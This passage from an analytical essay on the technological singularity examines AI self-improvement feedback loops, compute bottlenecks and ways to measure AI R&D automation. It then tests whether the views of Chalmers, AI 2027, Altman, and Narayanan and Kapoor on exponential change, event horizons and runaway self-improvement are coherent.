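A loop that is too weak to sustain itself still speeds up progress. Write k for the product r × a × b, which corresponds to the average in Yudkowsky's chain reaction. Each improvement from an outside input, such as more staff, makes AI more useful for research and so leads to k further improvements. If k is below one, the chain dies out, and the total number of improvements is

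1 / (1 − k).

As long as outside inputs keep growing exponentially, progress eventually settles at 1/(1 − k) times its old pace, with a shorter but constant doubling time.

With k at 0.5, the pace doubles and stays there. METR's range for Anthropic, from 1.3 to 3, corresponds to values of k from 0.23 to 0.67, all too low for a runaway. So progress can follow a steady exponential curve even with a quite strong feedback loop. The result resembles the surge Max More expected, though he attributed the limit to experiments and slow institutions.

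This reading assumes that the pace has stopped rising, but nobody knows whether it has. A runaway acceleration would double the pace before raising it tenfold, and it could be at that earlier stage now. The formula also leaves out the growth in training compute, which makes AI researchers more capable and speeds up progress even without better algorithms.

Even if k is above one, it may not stay there. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts" that occur when AI improves only one part of a process. Suppose that training a model takes two steps of 50 units of compute each, and AI makes the second step ten times as efficient. The total falls from 100 units to 55. Eliminating the second step entirely would then save only five more units, so any larger saving has to come from the first step. During the spurt, a forecaster might easily mistake it for the start of an explosion.

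Experiments could also become a bottleneck, since researchers need computers to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether more thinking can make up for a shortage of computing power. If it can, a large number of AIs doing research could speed up progress on a fixed stock of chips; otherwise, they would mostly be waiting to run experiments. Whitfill and Wu both later worked on Cunningham's paper, which calls their findings inconclusive, partly because larger models may require larger experiments.

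*Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in the AI newsletter Interconnects, predicts that progress will look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight, because more work is wasted or repeated as companies add agents and computing power to a problem. The Epoch index and METR's horizons show no such slowdown so far. METR also said publicly in November that it had seen no evidence of a serious obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its mind about these obstacles several times during its visit.

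### Observations that would tell the views apart

Measuring Anthropic's pace twice more with the same method would provide the most useful evidence. Suppose the share of work that Claude leads rises from 26% to 80%. If the pace hardly changes, that would favor a steady exponential curve, with a feedback loop that is weak or has hit a bottleneck. If the doubling time halves again, and the next halving takes less time than the last, a runaway becomes much more plausible. The measurements must first become more precise, because a rise from 1.9 to 2.5 would still fall within the current confidence interval.

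Forecasters can also watch what happens to AI progress when outside inputs, such as computing power, grow more slowly. Local opposition, which could contribute to such a slowdown, stopped at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026. If AI progress slowed along with growth in computing power, the earlier acceleration probably depended on hardware and spending. If progress kept accelerating, the feedback loop of AI improving AI would be the main cause.

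Forecasters could test whether a new training method explains the faster progress by comparing two companies that use it, only one of which lets AI do much of its research. The method should help both companies. If the one that relies more on AI progressed faster, that would be evidence for the feedback loop, provided the two had similar staff and computers. Gains from a training method should also fade once researchers have found the easy improvements, unless AI keeps finding new ones.

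Most of the data needed to answer this question is still inside AI companies. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, concluded in *When AI Builds AI* that existing evidence isn't good enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research. It also concluded that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect in advance or rule out. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies track how researchers spend their time and how much of the research budget goes to computers instead of people.

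Cunningham and colleagues would also like companies to run experiments in which teams get randomly chosen amounts of research labor and computing power, and to measure how much progress each team makes. That would be expensive with human researchers, so they suggest using AI labor instead. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computers, or both.

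## Which combinations of the three claims are coherent?

A person can accept or deny each of the three strong claims, which makes eight possible positions. Four texts written since Yudkowsky's division help to show which of them people take:

- The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's argument for an intelligence explosion into numbered premises.
- Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, told a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent.
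- Sam Altman (2025), in *The Gentle Singularity*, gave his view of the coming decade as head of OpenAI.
- Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, argued against expecting a fast takeoff.

The table uses the strictest version of each strong claim. Change is exponential and keeps the same doubling time beyond the threshold, nothing past the event horizon can be predicted, and self-improvement runs away, with each doubling taking less time than the last. "No" means that someone denies the claim, not that they have no opinion.

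| Exponential curve | Total horizon | Runaway loop | Is it consistent? | Smallest repair | Closest position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No. Dates beyond the threshold contradict the horizon, and a constant doubling time contradicts the runaway. | Smooth curve and partial horizon | Vinge in 1993, though his curve stops at the threshold |
| Yes | Yes | No | No. Dates beyond the threshold contradict the horizon. | Partial horizon | Nobody discussed here |
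| Yes | No | Yes | No. The doubling time can't both stay constant and shrink. | Smooth curve | Kurzweil in 2005, who had already made this repair |
| Yes | No | No | Yes | None | Altman, roughly |
| No | Yes | Yes | It could be true, but nobody could have a good reason to believe it. | Partial horizon | Yudkowsky in 1998 |
| No | Yes | No | It could be true, but nobody could have a good reason to believe it. | Partial horizon | Nobody discussed here |
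| No | No | Yes | Yes | None | Yudkowsky in 2007, Chalmers, *AI 2027* |
| No | No | No | Yes | None | Narayanan and Kapoor |

No combination that includes a total horizon is coherent. A total horizon rules out both asserting and denying the runaway, because "the loop will die out" is also a forecast about what smarter minds will achieve. Someone who insists on a total horizon can still be consistent if they end the curve at the threshold and take no position on the loop.

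An exponential curve and a runaway loop are easier to reconcile, because replacing "exponential" with "smooth" is consistent with Yudkowsky's wording. Someone who wants to keep the constant doubling time can weaken the runaway loop to a bounded one, in which progress speeds up to a steeper exponential and stays there. That is a larger concession, since a bounded loop can't reach superintelligence without outside inputs.

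### Chalmers and *AI 2027*

Chalmers uses "AI" for machines of at least average human intelligence, "AI+" for machines smarter than the smartest human, and "AI++" for machines that surpass the smartest human by as much as that human surpasses a mouse. He argues that AI will arrive within centuries, AI+ within decades of that, and AI++ within decades of AI+. Each step holds only "absent defeaters", that is, unless disasters, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention stop it.

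Chalmers's step to AI++ depends on what he calls a proportionality thesis, that more intelligent systems are proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. Good's argument needed a premise like this and didn't have one. To defend it, Chalmers compares the computing pioneer Alan Turing with an average person. He says the gap in design ability between them is relatively small, but Turing's ability led to a computer and the average person's to nothing of importance. This example shows that a small advantage can matter enormously once, but not that the next one will matter as much, as a chain reaction requires. Chalmers admits that diminishing returns may be the most serious structural obstacle, and adds that a large gain in speed could still produce some of the effects of an explosion.

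He rejects the other two strong claims. He thinks software is the main bottleneck, so hardware curves are a poor guide to when AI will arrive. In 2010, he gave better than even odds of human-level AI before 2100 and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. He accepts only a partial event horizon. He writes that we don't know what a world after the singularity will be like, but he expects a great deal of science if people build AI+ systems that value scientific progress and those systems build successors with the same values. His claim about the intelligence explosion is also more cautious than Yudkowsky's, since he allows that it may take decades.

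*AI 2027* mostly extends straight trend lines for computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores through 2025 and 2026. In 2027, AI's own research begins to bend those lines upward. The paper calls these effects "inherently much less predictable", but it still predicts that an AI will outperform the best human coders in March 2027 and that superintelligence will arrive in December. Algorithmic progress runs at four times the human pace in March, ten times in June and 50 times in September. The paper allows that the year's progress could happen up to about five times faster or slower, so it might take anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

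The runaway in this story eventually ends because, according to the text, AIs working at 100 times the human pace would also exhaust the available improvements 100 times sooner. If human researchers would hit hard limits after five to ten years, the AIs would hit them after 18 to 37 days. This is compatible with Yudkowsky's strong claim, which requires only that AIs reach superintelligence before they hit the limits.

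*AI 2027* gives exact months, but it does not seem to hold the strong claim of accelerating change. According to a later note, 2027 was only the most likely year, and the writers' median dates were later. By July 2025, three months after publication, they had delayed their median date for the superhuman coder by a year and a half. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, and that vaguer statements are more likely to be true. He thought specific hypotheses were worth writing down even when each one is unlikely, which is a much weaker claim than saying that future technologies can be dated.

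### Altman's three metaphors

Altman uses the vocabulary of all three schools. He writes that "we are past the event horizon", calls technological progress "one smooth curve" and describes today's AI tools as "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". If he meant each phrase as a strong claim, his essay would be inconsistent.

His event horizon is partial at most, because he makes predictions about what lies beyond it. He expected systems with novel insights in 2026 and perhaps robots doing real-world tasks in 2027, and he thinks that people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes, though he finds it hard to imagine what they will have discovered by 2035. Fortune (2025) took the phrase to mean the point at which AI begins to improve itself. He may also have meant only that there is no way back, as with a black hole. Neither reading implies that smarter minds are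 unpredictable.

He asserts the core claim about self-improvement and leaves the rest conditional. He writes that if AI lets researchers do a decade's work in a year or a month, progress will be quite different. He expects superintelligence soon but doesn't say that a runaway loop will produce it. He says the singularity "happens bit by bit", which fits a bounded loop better, although he never denies the runaway outright.

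He comes closest to a strong claim when he says that exponential progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, and that living through it will probably feel manageable. The first part is true of exponential growth. If a technology doubles every two years, it will grow 32-fold in ten years, whether you start from 2025 or 2035. Each decade brings the same relative change as the one before, so people who coped with the last one have some reason to think they can cope with the next.

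That reassurance depends on a constant doubling time. If researchers did a decade's work every year, and a doubling required only research, each doubling would take about ten weeks instead of two years. Ten years would then bring 50 doublings rather than five, and experience of the previous decade would be little help in predicting the next.

The two parts of the essay are therefore in tension but consistent, since AI might speed up research once, after which progress would continue along a steeper exponential. Altman mostly relies on core claims, including a mild version of the event horizon school's claim, that the 2030s will probably be wildly different from any earlier time, though perhaps not in the most important ways. He also describes progress as exponential and hopes at the end that it will continue "smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully through superintelligence", which would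 be a strong claim if it were a prediction.

### A runaway that the world barely notices

Narayanan and Kapoor are harder to place than the table suggests. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, separate the invention of a method, such as a language model, from the products built with it and from their adoption. Adoption can be slow. According to figures from Altman, quoted by the technology publisher O'Reilly, less than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and less than 7% of its paying users had been using its reasoning models on a given day. So even if what models can do follows a smooth curve, we can't use that curve to reliably date their effects on society.

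Narayanan and Kapoor also see no need to describe a world beyond the one in their essay, because people will be better able to anticipate the next stage once they reach that world. This is a limit on foresight, but it comes from distance in time and shrinks as the next stage gets closer.

They reject fast takeoff, but their main thesis doesn't depend on that. They say in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that it would hold even if AI began to improve its own capabilities. Benefits and harms arise when people deploy a system, and many of the limits on its power lie outside it. Narayanan told O'Reilly that he didn't expect recursive self-improvement to be an exception. So an intelligence explosion could happen inside a laboratory while the rest of the world changed slowly.

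The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replied to *AI as Normal Technology* with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The reply names self-improvement as its biggest disagreement with that paper. It expects a self-improvement loop to begin within two to ten years and to end with AI so capable that estimates of what AI can't do become irrelevant. Another critical essay, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that AI's impact may be gradual but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies.

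The dispute is about whether a much smarter mind could get around limits such as regulation and slow adoption by customers. Figures on how many people choose a reasoning model can't settle this, because that model runs only when someone uses it. The AI Futures Project has no better evidence, since nobody has observed the kind of system it describes.

### Do the core claims support each other?

The core claim of the event horizon school is that technology will *shortly* improve on human intelligence. Accelerating change supports this claim, because faster progress makes it more likely that the improvement will come soon.

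But smarter minds could also arrive without any acceleration. Sandberg describes a model in which machine intelligence grows at a constant rate while human intelligence stays the same. Suppose machines gain one unit a year and the whole human range covers three units. In three years, machines go from less intelligent than every human to more intelligent than any human. This would look sudden to people who notice differences within the human range much more than differences below it.

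Acceleration also does not depend on smarter minds. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace the idea to the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling of coal extraction, long before the first electronic computer.

Accelerating change and the feedback loop are more closely related, since both describe technology feeding on itself. In the loop, the technology is a mind. Past acceleration is therefore some evidence that a loop of this kind could work, but most people have already taken it into account. For any two claims A and B,

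P(B | A) / P(B) = P(A | B) / P(A),

and the right-hand side can't be larger than 1/P(A). If you are already 95% sure that change is faster now than 500 years ago, becoming certain of it can raise a 40% belief in the loop to 42% at most. The part of the core claim that people still doubt, that the coming decades will bring much more change than the recent past, could give more support. It is also harder to establish.

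Hanson's view of long-run growth shows how far acceleration might go without one machine or laboratory getting far ahead of the rest. In a commentary that Chalmers answers in *The Singularity: A Reply*, Hanson called the conclusion of Chalmers's original paper too weak to be significant and pointed out that intelligence is already growing in other ways. IQ scores rise by about three points a decade (the Flynn effect), and culture makes whole societies more capable. He thought these trends would eventually lead to superintelligence by themselves.

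Chalmers replied that Hanson had ignored the timescale. Three IQ points a decade is 90 points in 300 years, which might produce people smarter than anyone alive today, but not by as much as a human is smarter than a mouse. Cultural and economic growth might be more powerful. But Hanson himself thought the last increase of that size had taken 100,000 years, and Chalmers found no argument for why the next one should take only centuries.

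Hanson's position is coherent, even though Chalmers is right that the Flynn effect is too slow, because growth can speed up across a whole economy without any single project getting far ahead. Sandberg treats "local or global" as a separate question about the singularity. Yudkowsky's strong claim is compatible with either answer, since a runaway process spread over thousands of companies would also fit his wording.

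The remaining pair is the event horizon and the feedback loop. The loop's core claim is only about what happens once smarter minds exist, so it makes a strange future more likely if they arrive, without making the first ones more likely to arrive.

Chalmers points out that there is a gap even here, because an ability that improves itself may not improve other abilities. If machines kept getting better at programming but no better at science, politics or war, there would be a feedback loop, but the future might still look fairly familiar. He suspects that the self-improving ability will bring enough of the others with it, partly because a very good designer can build a machine with abilities that the designer lacks.

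### Does the division fit the debate?

Few authors hold the strong claims as Yudkowsky worded them. Even people who define the singularity by combining several ideas tend to leave out the total horizon. The philosopher David Thorstad describes the singularity hypothesis as accelerating growth in machine intelligence, an explosion that follows from it, and then a fundamental discontinuity in history. He adds that our fate after the discontinuity depends largely on how we interact with artificial agents, which someone who believed in a total horizon couldn't predict.

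Chalmers's commentators also disagreed mainly about one claim, the intelligence explosion. By his count, about four fully endorsed it, about seven fully rejected it, and most of the others leaned one way or the other.

This is a good objection to sorting people into schools. It is a weaker objection to the list of claims, which still helps readers work out what someone is committed to. Without the list, a reader of Altman's essay could easily mistake "event horizon" for a claim about prediction, or miss that his reassurance depends on a constant doubling time.

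The division also leaves out some views, such as the idea of an inflection point after which progress slows. Yudkowsky excluded this idea in his text for MIRI because the Extropians had given a definition but no argument.

Sandberg supplies one. Suppose that there is a finite amount K of useful knowledge to discover, and that new facts get harder to find as people learn more. Knowledge X might then follow the equation

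dX/dt = g(K − X)X,

where g is a constant. The growth rate is g(K − X), which falls as X approaches K. When people know 1% of what there is to know, the growth rate is still 99% of its original value. At 10% it is 90% of that value, and at 50% it is half. Beyond that point, even the amount that people learn each year starts to shrink.

This argument has premises and a conclusion, so it passes Yudkowsky's test. It contradicts the claim that exponential growth continues forever, though a forecaster who saw only the early part of the curve could hardly tell whether it would later slow. It doesn't contradict an intelligence explosion if superintelligence arrives before progress slows, as it does in *AI 2027*.

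Fisher and Severini identify another missing view. Vinge's 1993 essay relies on competition as well as acceleration and the runaway. Vinge argues that people have so much to gain from building superintelligent machines first that they won't stop trying. Fisher and Severini propose calling this a "competition explosion".

Competition between countries bears directly on the obstacle to an intelligence explosion that Chalmers considers most likely, a decision by people or machines not to go ahead. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy, they agreed that their government probably wouldn't try to prevent an explosion, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to get there first. If they were right, competition makes an explosion more likely. But it could also lead to a global war, one of the disasters that Chalmers says might stop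 technological progress before the threshold.
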